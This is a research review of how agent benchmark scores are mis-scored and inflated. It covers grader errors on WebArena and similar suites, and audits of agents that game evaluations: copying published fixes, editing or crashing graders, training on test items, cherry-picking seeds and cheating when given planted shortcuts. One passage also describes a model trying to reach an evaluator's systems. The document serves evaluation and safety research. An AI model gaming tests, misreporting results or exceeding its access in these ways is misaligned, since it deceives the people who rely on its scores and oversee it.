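WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and a code-hosting site. In many tasks, the agent answers a question, and the grader compares the answer with a stored one. According to *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper presenting a web agent, 176 tasks require only that the answer contain certain text. A wrong answer can pass if it includes that text. Another 45 require an exact match, so a correct answer can fail because of its wording.

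The Surfer 2 paper addressed both problems by having language models judge the answers. It also corrected errors in the tasks, from small typos to contradictions that changed the result. Because the developers were grading their own agent, their corrected score is weaker evidence than one from an outside audit, even though some of the changes made the grading stricter.

The software company ServiceNow released *WebArena-Verified*, a repaired version of the WebArena benchmark that uses no judging models or loose text matching. Reviewers checked every task, reference answer and grader by hand. The agent now gives its answer in a fixed format, and when a task requires changing something on a site, the grader checks the site's stored data. The paper *WebArena Verified* reports that the changes reduced false negatives, meaning correct work scored as a failure, by about 11% for one baseline agent.

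Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, counted the individual grading corrections for GPT-5.5. The researchers, from the company Techtouch and the Institute of Science Tokyo, ran the model on a 165-task subset of WebArena in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 actions and with or without written guidance on using the sites. People then reviewed every run that the original grader had failed.

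| Setting | Passes reported | Passes after review | Failures restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 actions, no guidance | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) | 9 |
| 15 actions, guidance | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) | 12 |
| 25 actions, no guidance | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) | 14 |
| 25 actions, guidance | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) | 12 |

The reviewers changed 47 of 468 failures (10%) to passes, which raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 points. They changed a verdict only if evidence such as screenshots or the state of the site showed that the agent had completed the task. A claim of success in the agent's notes was not enough. Typically, the agent had given a correct answer in the wrong format or had successfully changed a site in a way that the grader's rule missed.

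These errors can also distort comparisons. In the reported scores, an agent without guidance passed six fewer tasks with 25 actions than with 15. After the review, the difference was one task. Anyone relying on the original grader could have concluded that a longer run hurts the agent, when most of the difference came from the grading.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar error rate in public runs by a range of agents. The study examined 150 runs that five web and desktop benchmarks had scored as failures. Two judging models labelled all 150, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104, including every run on which the models disagreed.

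| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 150 | 16 (10.7%) | 7 (4.7%) |

In one OSWorld task, the agent had to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. AssistantBench uses the live web, and one of its runs failed because one search engine returned an error and another required proof that the user was human. WorkArena's graders check fields in a company database, and the reviewers found no wrong verdicts among its 24 runs. With so few runs per benchmark, the differences between the benchmarks' error rates are uncertain, and the overall share of wrong verdicts (15.3%) could plausibly be between 10% and 22%.

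When some of an agent's failures are really successes, the correction to its score depends on how often it failed. If 10.7% of failures are really successes, an agent with a reported score of 30% would gain 7.5 points (0.107 × 70), which is close to the average gain of 7.1 points in Gan and colleagues' review. An agent with a score of 60% would gain only 4.3 points. The broken tasks don't belong in this calculation because nobody knows whether the agent would have passed a working version. It is better to drop or repair them than to count them as successes.

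Neither audit reviewed any passes. Gan and colleagues and Dong and colleagues therefore restored failures but overturned nothing, and their corrections could only raise the scores. The true score is

reported score − undeserved passes + wrongly failed runs

and they measured only the last term. In Gan and colleagues' best setting, the reviewers restored 12 runs to the original 51 passes. The reported score would be inflated overall only if more than 12 of those 51 passes, about a quarter, were undeserved. Loose text matching makes some undeserved passes likely, but a quarter would be a lot for an agent that is simply trying to do the tasks.

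BenchJack's exploit program could pass almost every WebArena task without doing any work, while the human reviewers found GPT-5.5's score on the benchmark too low. Both results can be true because an agent that never looks for the stored answers doesn't benefit from having access to them, but still loses credit whenever the grader rejects a correct answer.

### Graders tested with known wrong results

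Auditors can look for undeserved passes without waiting for an agent to produce one, by giving the grader results whose quality they already know. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Veritas*, a preprint mainly from ByteDance, to find out which official graders they could trust. For terminal tasks, they submitted the results of the reference solution, of a solution cut short and of doing nothing, as well as the correct final state with one output file corrupted.

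On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the graders for 6 of 66 tasks accepted a corrupted output. On TB-Science, a set of scientific tasks done through the command line, the graders for 3 of 70 tasks did. On Agents' Last Exam, which includes work in desktop applications, the graders for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one.

These rates measure how often graders are faulty and don't depend on what any agent did. A grader that misses a corrupted file raises an agent's score only if the agent submits a result with a similar defect. The 6 faulty tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0 make up 9% of those tested, so an agent that solved none of the 6 properly but got credit for all of them would gain only 9 points on that set. By contrast, an exploit of the shared environment can affect every task at once.

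Zhang and colleagues checked whether a grader detects ordinary mistakes, whereas BenchJack searches for ways to defeat the grader. A benchmark could do well on either test and badly on the other, so the two are complementary.

Shao and colleagues describe another fault in a Terminal-Bench task based on the programming game Core War. The grader kept some of its state between evaluations, which the agent could exploit. This is a single case, and checking only that the first evaluation was graded correctly would not have revealed the fault.

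### Crashed servers in a security benchmark

CAISI's audit measured how often ordinary agents gamed the grader. Its internal version of CVE-Bench asks agents to exploit specific, publicly known flaws in servers. Hamin and Edelman report that 4.80% of runs succeeded by cheating. In these runs, the agent crashed the server with a generic attack, as in the flooding case described earlier.

This 4.8% rate is the highest in CAISI's table, 24 times the 0.2% rate for grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified. Like CAISI's other rates, it is a lower bound. It is a share of all runs, so counting the confirmed cases as failures would lower the pass rate by 4.8 points, whatever the pass rate was.

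As with any disqualification, the 4.8 points are an upper bound on the inflation from these cases. To measure the actual inflation, an evaluator would have to change the grader to accept only evidence of the intended attack, then rerun the tasks.

### Four paired scores

Machine-learning and optimisation tasks are usually scored with a number, such as a trained model's accuracy or a program's running time. The agent can sometimes see how the scoring program works, which makes it easier to game. Buntz mentions an extreme example from METR's 2025 work with o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On certain tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the models could see the scoring function, and reward hacking reached 100% of runs.

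A rate like this does not show how much the score rose. Shao and colleagues collected several cases in which they could compare a score earned through a fault with the score without it:

| Case | Fault | Gap | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal discovery, MLS-Bench | The order of the data columns gave away the answer | 0.621 | Constructed probe |
| WildClawBench | The grader gave full marks to an empty submission | 1.00 | One run, scored again with a repaired check |
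| EdgeBench | Feedback on submissions revealed a hidden target | 0.835 | Reported by the benchmark's developers |
| EdgeBench | The grading procedure had a loophole | 0.859 | Reported by the benchmark's developers |

All four are single cases with a known fault, so they do not show how often such faults determine a score. Averaging their gaps would not give an estimate for any benchmark.

The cases also have different origins. The causal-discovery score, which rose from 0.018 to 0.639, came from a probe that the researchers built to test their audit method. The probe shows that the fault could make a weak method look good, but when the researchers audited 139 ordinary runs on MLS-Bench Lite, they found no agent exploiting it or any other fault.

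The empty WildClawBench submission came from a real run on a benchmark of long, practical tasks. Its gap of 1.00 is the easiest to interpret because an empty submission should score zero. The EdgeBench cases arose while that benchmark was being built and its developers were still looking for weaknesses. The developers used what they learned to argue for stronger isolation, hidden evaluation and limits on feedback, so these gaps are evidence about an unfinished design and may not apply to the benchmark's current scores.

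The choice of comparison also affects the size of a gap. In the causal-discovery probe, the submission's method scored 0.018 without help from the column order. An agent that could not use the order might have tried a better method and scored higher. The gap of 0.621 therefore measures how much the order added to this submission's score, but it may overstate the inflation.

### Submissions that look normal

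Two other probes by Shao and colleagues show why a reviewer who reads only the submitted code can miss a fault. One benchmark timed an algorithm after a warm-up run on the same inputs. The agent's program stored the warm-up results and looked them up during the timed run, which took about 0.009 milliseconds. Storing results for reuse is a standard programming technique, and it became a shortcut only because the benchmark timed the program on inputs it had already processed.

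In the other probe, the agent had to learn by trial and error which of several options gave the highest reward. The benchmark generated its random numbers in a predictable way, so the agent worked out the sequence and chose the best option in every round. It did not open any private files. A reviewer could recognise the problem only by comparing the agent's code with the program that generated the task.

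Shao and colleagues report no gap for either probe, and because both cases were constructed, they can't show how often the problem occurs. They do show that re-grading can work much better here than it does for copied answers. An auditor could time the same program on fresh inputs, or run the same decision method with different random numbers. Either check should remove the advantage, and neither requires judging the agent's intentions.

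### Agents that can edit the grader

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measures what happens when the scoring script sits in a folder that the agent can change. The agents worked on three small tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and recognising whether a sentence is positive or negative. They could propose changes to any file in the folder. They were told to improve the score, with no mention of tampering.

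The agents tried to change the scoring in half of their runs. When they could edit the scoring script, these attempts succeeded, and reported scores rose well above the true ones. Atinafu and Cohen then computed the score with a protected copy of the script. The rate of successful tampering necessarily fell to zero, because the harness replaced whatever score the agent's version reported. This protection increased the median running time by 25% to 31%.

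The rate of one half is poor evidence about current agents. The study used TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and a version of Qwen1.5 with 7 billion, both far smaller and older than the models in the other audits. It also combined equal numbers of runs from two agent set-ups and reported a rate of 0.5 for each model, which is the result we would expect if one set-up always changed the script and the other never did. If that happened, the rate reflects the set-ups more than any tendency of the models.

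Atinafu and Cohen also ran two scripted attacks, one that tampered with the scoring and one that read held-out test data. With no protection, both attacks worked in all 120 runs for each model. Protecting only the scoring script or only the test data left the other exposed, but protecting both stopped both attacks. Like BenchJack's, these results are upper bounds, because the attack scripts existed only to attack the benchmark.

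The logs show no attempts by the ordinary agents to read the test data, but the logging could miss files opened by a separate program that the agent's code had started. Atinafu and Cohen also ran a control in which the agent changed nothing. When the scoring was unprotected, the reported and reference scores still disagreed in 7 of 120 runs with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen. They counted these runs as inconclusive, since a mismatch alone doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the score.

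### Training on the test

PostTrainBench provides a cheating rate for much more capable agents. An agent gets ten hours on one graphics processor to train a small language model for one of six existing tests. The benchmark's auditors checked whether the agent had put test items into the training data or used a model the rules did not allow. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lists the rulings for 90 runs, of which the auditors judged 11 (12%) to be cheating.

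| Test for which the agent trained a model | Runs ruled cheating |
|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 8 of 14 |
| Arena-Hard (writing) | 2 of 20 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 1 of 20 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0 of 15 |
| HumanEval (programming exercises) | 0 of 11 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 0 of 10 |

Eight of the 11 cases come from one test, BFCL. Without it, the overall rate falls from 12% to 4% (3 in 76), so the 12% figure doesn't describe any single task well. A different mix of tasks would have produced a very different average, even with the same agents.

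When an agent trains a model on test items, the grader correctly measures the model's performance on those items, but the score is no longer a measure of how it would do on new ones. This is similar to special-casing visible tests in a coding task, except that the special cases are stored in the model's parameters, where nobody can read them. The training data and the agent's trace are therefore better evidence of whether this happened than the finished model is.

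Shi and colleagues also had a language model check for a wider range of rule-breaking, and it flagged 23 of 91 runs. The agents differed in how they broke the rules. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 accounted for 24 instances of rule-breaking, and in 22 of them the agent wrote training data from test items. Typically, the agent tested the model, read which items the model had failed, wrote examples that covered those items and tested again.

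OpenAI's models broke the rules less often and rarely touched the test items. In three of their four violations, the agent trained several models by the same method with different random seeds and kept the one with the best test score. This inflates the score even though every model is genuine. If five models are equally good and their scores vary only by chance and are normally distributed, the best of the five is expected to score about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Under the auditors' narrower criteria, this would not be cheating, so their 12% excludes a common way of overstating a result.

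Such chance differences can be large compared with real progress. Shi and colleagues also examined runs in a contest to train a small language model faster. Repeating the same configuration changed the result by more than most deliberate changes did, and only 16% of the experiments that agents described as improvements beat the best result so far. These mistaken claims aren't reward hacking, but an agent that submits its best score from many noisy attempts benefits from the same chance variation.

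The PostTrainBench rulings do not show how much the cheating raised the scores. Measuring that would require repeating the 11 runs with the agents unable to access the test items, several times each to average out chance. Repeating all 11 once would take at most 110 hours on a single graphics processor.

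## Why inflation differs between task types

When Shao and colleagues ran HackDetect on 2,385 traces from 15 agent benchmarks, it flagged two thirds of the traces on some benchmarks and none on others. They conclude that a benchmark fails because of the shortcut it makes available, and that subject and difficulty alone don't explain the failure. If they are right, coding scores are not inherently less trustworthy than web scores, and developers can fix either kind of benchmark by closing the shortcut. The table shows some of their results.

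| Benchmark | Tasks | Traces audited | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | Research questions | 494 | 67.0% |
| AutoLab | Long research and engineering tasks | 36 | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified † | Code repair | 106 | 21.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro † | Code repair | 130 | 10.8% |
| Terminal-Bench † | Command-line work | 52 | 7.7% |
| DeepSWE | Original coding tasks | 111 | 4.5% |
| Hy-BrowseComp Pro ‡ | Web research | 300 | 1.0% |
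| MLS-Bench Lite | Machine-learning research | 139 | 0% |
| Hy-SWE Max ‡ | Coding | 300 | 0% |

† Only traces that already looked suspicious. ‡ Internal Tencent suite.

### What the percentages count

None of these figures is a drop in score, and they don't all count the same thing. The Frontier Science rate is a share of passing runs. In the rows marked †, the researchers audited only suspicious traces, so the rate for the whole benchmark could be much lower. If the 106 Verified traces came from one run on each of the 500 tasks and the other 394 runs were clean, the rate would be 4.6%, about the same as on DeepSWE.

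AutoLab's 66.7% is the share of tasks where a shortcut was available, whether or not the agent used it. One task asks for a program that sorts 50 million integers quickly. The harness uses the same integers in five timed trials, so a program could sort them once and return the stored result in the other four. The agent wrote a genuine sort instead. Another task asks for a very small neural network that plays a simple board game well. The test positions and their correct answers were stored where the agent's program could read them, but the audit doesn't establish that it did. The researchers also describe an AutoLab fault that could force a score of zero regardless of what the agent did.

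To compare such figures, it helps to split u, the share of runs that the agent passed by a shortcut, into two parts. Let r be the share of runs in which a shortcut is within reach, and t the share of those runs in which the agent takes it and passes. Then u = r × t, and

inflation = r × t × (1 − q)

where q is still the fraction of shortcut passes that the agent would have earned anyway. If a shortcut is within reach in 60% of runs, the agent passes by it in half of those, and q is 0.7, the inflation is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9 points. When the score is a number rather than a pass or fail, the average gap G takes the place of 1 − q. In these terms, the AutoLab audit measured an r of about 0.67 and left t mostly unknown.

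### Does exposure matter more than subject?

The argument that it does has three premises:

1. An agent can inflate a score only if a shortcut is within its reach.
2. What is within reach depends on how the developers built the tasks.
3. Developers tend to build tasks of the same form in the same way. Code-repair benchmarks reuse public bugs, for example, and security benchmarks reuse old competitions.

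If all three hold, differences between task types mostly reflect how developers built the tasks.

The first premise is close to a definition, and it leaves open how much inflation there is when r is high.

Individual cases show that a shortcut can come from a task's source rather than its subject matter. In a SWE-Bench Pro task from OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue, the task's identifier contained the hash of the public commit it was based on. The agent downloaded the project, searched its history for the fix and checked out the finished files.

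The third premise is plausible, but it makes the thesis hard to test. If most code-repair tasks have published fixes and most web-navigation tasks don't, a comparison of the two can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of how the tasks were built. Comparisons that keep the form of the task roughly constant are more useful, and the HackDetect table allows three.

Agents search the web on both Frontier Science and Hy-BrowseComp Pro, but the flagged rates are 67.0% and 1.0%. The Frontier Science rate is still 34.5% when flagged passes are counted as a share of all runs. One plausible reason for the gap is that agents can find the published papers behind the Frontier Science questions. The same behavior could also be flagged only on Frontier Science, because finding the page that contains the answer is a shortcut there but is the task itself on Hy-BrowseComp Pro. The choice of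 agents may matter too, since GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6 produced the Frontier Science traces, while Claude Opus 4.8 was the default for the other benchmarks.

**Machine learning.** The figures for AutoLab (66.7%) and MLS-Bench Lite (0%) aren't directly comparable, because the first is the share of tasks with a reachable shortcut and the second is the share of runs with a misleading score. MLS-Bench also has shortcuts, such as the column order in the causal-discovery probe, but the audited agents didn't exploit them. So r is above zero on both benchmarks, and this pair provides no evidence that exposure explains the difference.

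**Coding.** For coding benchmarks, the kinds of shortcut agents took are more informative than the rates. The flagged traces from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual include uses of published answers, while those from DeepSWE and FrontierSWE include none. On those two benchmarks, agents used information that should have been hidden or predictable features of the tasks, and some on FrontierSWE exploited the grading procedure. All five benchmarks test coding and had the same default agent, but the shortcuts varied with how developers had built the tasks. Preselecting suspicious traces affects this comparison less than it affects the rates, so this comparison is the best support in the table for the thesis.

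The table has other weaknesses as a test. Dividing its fifteen benchmarks by subject leaves few in each group, and the researchers acknowledge that the judge's settings and the review policy differed between batches. The criteria may also have differed. One AutoLab task asks for a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts any 16 numbers, with as few comparisons as possible. The agent submitted a published network of 60 comparisons without any search of its own, and the audit counted the score as misleading. But the agent may have remembered the network, and the Frontier Science audit excluded answers recalled without tools.

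Pooling the benchmarks doesn't solve the problem. Shao and colleagues report that published answers account for 86.1% of 352 misleading traces. But 331 of those traces appear to come from Frontier Science, because the four other benchmarks with comparable audits account for the remaining 21. The 86.1% therefore describes Frontier Science more than agent benchmarks in general.

The harness matters as much as the benchmark. HackDetect flagged 10.8% of a set of SWE-Bench Pro traces that had already been identified as suspicious. Cursor's auditor found fixes copied from the web in 57% of all Claude Opus 4.8 runs on the same benchmark. If Shao and colleagues used their default model here too, the two rates differ more than fivefold for the same model and benchmark. Differences in network access, effort settings or criteria could each have contributed.

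Sealed reruns are a better test because they change only the exposure. Cursor's restrictions lowered Composer 2.5's score on SWE-Bench Pro by 20.7 points, which is strong evidence that exposure causes inflation. The same restrictions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than a point. Exposure is therefore necessary for inflation, but the size of the effect also depends on the agent.

### Ten kinds of work with a planted shortcut

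Another test is to give agents a shortcut in every kind of task and see whether they use it equally often. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for AI Safety, includes 13 such environments and two chat settings, grouped into ten categories of work.

In one environment, the agent competes in a geography game where it has to work out where a photograph was taken. The image's metadata names a file that contains the coordinates. Trying to read or use the file counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails, but noticing its name doesn't. In the prompt, the researchers describe situations, such as a competition or a job interview, in which a person would understand that the work should be their own, but they don't explicitly forbid using the file.

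Overall rates for nine current agents ranged from 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) to 78% (Grok 4.7). The table shows rates in five categories for some of these agents, along with the unweighted average of all nine.

| Category | Planted shortcut | Claude Fable 5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Average of nine agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical research | A claimed proof | 92% | 52% | 98% | 83% |
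| Knowledge work | A competitor's finished work | 100% | 100% | 40% | 65% |
| Creative writing | Another candidate's story | 5% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Board games | A chess or Go engine | 2% | 0% | 93% | 43% |
| Software engineering | The fix in the project history | 10% | 68% | 5% | 22% |

Claude Fable 5.1 tried to cheat in only 2% of board games but in every knowledge-work task, where the agent prepares documents for a client. (Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026), which covered an earlier set of results, gave 5% for games.)

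Average rates range from 22% to 83% across task categories, nearly as wide as the range between agents. Since every category has a reachable shortcut, this spread counts against a strong version of the thesis, in which exposure to shortcuts alone explains the differences.

Most categories contain a single environment, so a low cheating rate may depend on how visible the clue was or how the prompt described the situation, rather than on the subject. The agents also differ in which categories they cheat in most. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at board games and always did in knowledge work, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more than twice as often at games as in knowledge work.

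A single model's rate in a category such as mathematics or games depends partly on the harness, and changing the harness can reverse the order of two categories. Phan and colleagues compared the model developers' own harnesses with a general one, Terminus-2. GPT-6 Astra's average rate hardly changed, but its rate fell from 90% to 50% in mathematics and rose from 25% to 57.5% in board games. Muse Spark 1.3's average rose from 41.6% to 96.6%.

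CheatBench measures agents' tendency to cheat, not score inflation on any real benchmark. The researchers planted the shortcuts, so r does not measure how often other benchmarks have them. They also count attempts rather than successful passes, and they don't measure how often the agent would have succeeded honestly, so q is unknown. Phan and colleagues caution that a low cheating rate shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted.

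### Published answers and reachable graders

Several features of a task can affect r, t or q, and the evidence for them varies in quality.

**Published answers** mainly raise r. The sealed reruns provide controlled evidence of this for code repair. The evidence for science questions and security challenges is only suggestive, because the audits did not repeat those runs with the papers or write-ups blocked.

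**A visible or editable grader** also raises r. Atinafu and Cohen's controlled test of a protected scoring script is evidence that closing this route works, but neither that test nor BenchJack's exploits show how often current agents would use it. Even when r is high, t can be very low. In AutoLab, 19 of the 24 exposed tasks had a fault in the grading procedure or disclosed information that should have been hidden, yet the agents whose runs Shao and colleagues describe in detail mostly did the work.

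An agent can exploit some grader faults only if it can submit repeatedly and get feedback each time. In one EdgeBench task, the grader reported an error for each test case, which let an agent reconstruct the hidden targets over more than 400 submissions. In another, the grader reused its random seed, so the agent could infer the seed and optimise for it. These cases suggest that feedback matters, but they are not controlled tests of its effect.

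### Strictness, length and difficulty

**Grader strictness** determines which results earn credit. Re-grading gives controlled evidence of this because the patches stay the same, yet some that had passed fail stronger tests. It doesn't show whether agents would have worked differently if they had expected a stricter grader. Phan and colleagues list the grader's ability to detect invalid submissions among the factors that still need investigation.

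Open-ended work is often hard to grade strictly. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports spontaneous reward hacking in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of runs on narrowly specified ones, though the tasks also differ in ways other than how strictly they are graded.

**Longer tasks** may inflate scores more because they give an agent more time to find a shortcut and more ways to leave work unfinished. SpecBench provides suggestive evidence, since its gaps grew with program size, but its larger programs also had fewer visible tests for their size. A better test would lengthen a task without changing the individual steps. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) is suitable for this because agents can do its tasks singly or in chains. Its overall results also varied by model. Across 13 models, the share of runs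 with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

**Difficulty relative to the agent** affects both t and q. A stuck agent has more reason to look for a shortcut and is less likely to have succeeded without one. In Dreadnode's study, cheating was most common on the challenges that no model first solved cleanly. In a CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 looked for a colleague's protein designs after the checking tool rejected seven of its own. It wrote that it shouldn't read them but opened the file in its next step.

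Impossible tasks are the extreme case. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes a security test that had no solution because the UK AI Security Institute had set it up wrongly. One model kept trying and ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's evaluation systems.

*ImpossibleBench* (2026) systematically studies reward hacking, including by agents that delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug. NIST reports that some leading models cheated in a majority of cases on the impossible tasks. Phan and colleagues point out that an agent may treat contradictory tests as a mistake, repair them and say so. High cheating rates on impossible tasks therefore don't translate directly into cheating rates on hard but sound ones.

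Difficulty can also reduce reward hacking. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave models programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. They counted a model as gaming the task if its code passed every test. The easy version of this task had one of the three highest average gaming rates among eight settings. This may reflect ability more than willingness to game the task, because a model that special-cased the wrong test still had to solve the problem to pass the others, and it could fail to do so on a hard problem.

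How task difficulty affects inflation depends on whether the shortcut replaces the work or is added to it. Copying a published fix replaces the work, so it helps more on harder tasks. Special-casing one faulty test helps only an agent that can do the rest of the task. Most of this evidence is suggestive, because the hard and easy tasks also differ in other ways.

An agent's ability also affects which exploits it can use. On matched CheatBench tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer agents did, and they acted on fewer of the clues they found. A benchmark that stays the same can therefore become easier to exploit as agents improve. But q also rises, because better agents can do more of the tasks honestly, so inflation could go up or down depending on which change is larger.

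### Instructions and training

**Instructions** are the best-tested factor because researchers can change a sentence and keep everything else the same. Instructions mostly affect t. Dreadnode's strictest instruction cut attempted cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs, although Kouremetis and colleagues found that four models cheated more under a stricter prompt. Phan and colleagues tested two reminders, "Don't cheat!" and a request for the agent's own work. Both could reduce cheating substantially, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked to submit its own work. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found large but incomplete reductions when they told models not to exploit particular features of a task or allowed them to withdraw from it.

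The stated purpose of a task can affect cheating as much as a prohibition does. An earlier chess experiment by another researcher asked agents to beat the best available chess algorithms, which arguably invites the use of a chess engine. When Phan and colleagues instead asked agents to demonstrate their chess ability against other players, cheating fell sharply, even though the task was still chess and the same shortcut was available.

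These effects can distort comparisons between task types because benchmarks have different rules. For example, AISI's security tasks set explicit limits, while CheatBench relies on implied ones. Mazeika, a CheatBench researcher, told IT Brew in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that reminders can sometimes control cheating, but that imprecise wording can have unintended consequences.

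The clearest way a task's subject could affect inflation is through training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the model gamed tasks more often after training, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. Averaged across models, the relative increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on other tasks.

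They suggest this is because much of the training takes place on coding tasks. If so, a coding benchmark and an office-work benchmark with equally reachable shortcuts could have different values of t. The comparison is fairly well controlled, since each pair starts from the same model, but some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated tasks to game them. The pattern may also have changed in newer models. Software engineering has the lowest average rate of the nine CheatBench categories that count attempts to cheat, and three of the nine agents never looked for the existing fix.

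### The usual pattern for each task type

The table combines these results with those from the audits in earlier sections. The figures apply to particular agents and harnesses, so they are examples rather than estimates for a whole field.

| Task type | Usual shortcut | u | q | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repair | Published fix | 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro | About 0.74 | About 14 points |
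| Web navigation | Reachable answers or loose matching | Not measured | Not measured | Unknown, but wrongly failed runs lower scores |
| Web research and science questions | Answer key or source paper | 0.38 for GPT-5.5 on Frontier Science; 0.01 on Hy-BrowseComp Pro | Not measured | 0 to 38 points; at most 1 point |
| Security | Published write-up | 0.15 without an instruction | Probably at least 0.6 on average | At most about 6 points |
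| Machine learning | Test items or a scoring fault | 0 on MLS-Bench Lite; 0.12 on PostTrainBench | Replaced by the gap G | Unknown, with large gaps in known cases |

In code repair, published fixes can make u high, but q is also high for strong models. Long programming projects fit this scheme less well, because SpecBench's gap between visible and held-out tests reflects both unfinished work and shortcuts, so it can't be used as a measure of u × (1 − q).

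On web-navigation tasks, r can be high even though an agent has little reason to leave the site it is working on. Shao and colleagues mention that WebArena's browser could open local files that reveal the task's configuration. These files can affect an agent's score only if the agent looks for them, which suggests a low t. This remains an assumption because the audits of ordinary runs reviewed only failures.

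For web research and science questions, u depends heavily on whether somebody has published the answer and whether finding it is the skill being tested. When q is unmeasured, the effect of a high u on the score is uncertain. A benchmark with unpublished questions can have a very low u even if its agents search the web often.

In security, the average inflation is modest, but q differs between most of Dreadnode's challenges and the three cryptography challenges that models could rarely solve without a write-up. Scores on a benchmark of challenges like those three could be inflated by nearly u.

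On machine learning tasks, cheating can be rare but greatly inflate the scores of the runs where it occurs. For example, if agents use test items in 12% of runs and each of those runs overstates its model's accuracy by 0.20, the benchmark's average rises by only 0.024, which could be mistaken for noise.

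## How accurate the audits are

Most of the hacking rates in the earlier sections depend on a judgement about each run by an auditor, which may be a language model, a person or a set of tests. The auditor can flag an honest run as a hack (a false positive) or miss a hack (a false negative).

### One detector, two benchmarks

Suppose a detector catches 90% of hacks (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs (its false-positive rate). An auditor applies it to 1,000 runs from each of two benchmarks. Agents hacked 300 runs on the first benchmark and 20 on the second.

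| | Hacking is common | Hacking is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 300 | 20 |
| Hacks caught | 270 | 18 |
| Hacks missed | 30 | 2 |
| Honest runs flagged | 35 | 49 |
| Precision | 89% | 27% |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. The detector works equally well on both benchmarks, but nearly three quarters of its flags on the second are false alarms because that benchmark has 980 honest runs and only 20 hacks.

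False alarms also distort a corrected score. Suppose the agent passed 600 runs on the second benchmark, including all 20 hacks. The detector then flags 29 of the 580 honest passes and 20 of the 400 honest failures. Disqualifying the flagged runs removes 47 passes (18 hacks and 29 honest passes) and lowers the score by 4.7 points, although hacking can't have added more than 2 points. The 20 false alarms on failed runs don't affect the score, but they raise the reported rate of hacking.

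An auditor who knows both error rates can still estimate how common hacking is:

share of hacks = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

On the second benchmark this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, or 2%, which is correct. If the auditor had assumed a false-positive rate of 6% instead of 5%, the estimate would have been 0.8%. When hacking is rare, a small error in the false-positive rate causes a large error in the estimate, and measuring that rate to within a percentage point takes many hundreds of hand-checked honest runs.

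### False alarms from model auditors

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports that METR found hacks in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%) when it evaluated GPT-5. METR's monitor missed 16.7% of hacks and had a false-positive rate of 4.6%. If those rates apply to the same runs, the monitor caught 15 hacks and raised about 35 false alarms, so about 30% of the runs it flagged contained hacks.

To test such monitors, METR (2025) released MALT, a collection of 10,919 traces from software and research tasks, of which people reviewed 2,690. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the misbehaviour in the reviewed traces. The misbehaviour included both reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Giving monitors access to the agent's private reasoning made little difference for reward hacking, probably because a hack is usually visible in the agent's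 code.

The reviewed traces include only 103 unprompted cases of reward hacking. METR found them by looking for odd scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and having models sort the traces. Hacks that leave no such signs are probably under-represented, so a monitor's recall on MALT may be higher than its recall on hacks in general. METR also estimates that 6% of the 8,229 unreviewed traces labelled honest have the wrong label. A monitor that correctly flagged a mislabelled trace would appear to have raised a false alarm. METR leaves the unreviewed traces out of its monitoring results.

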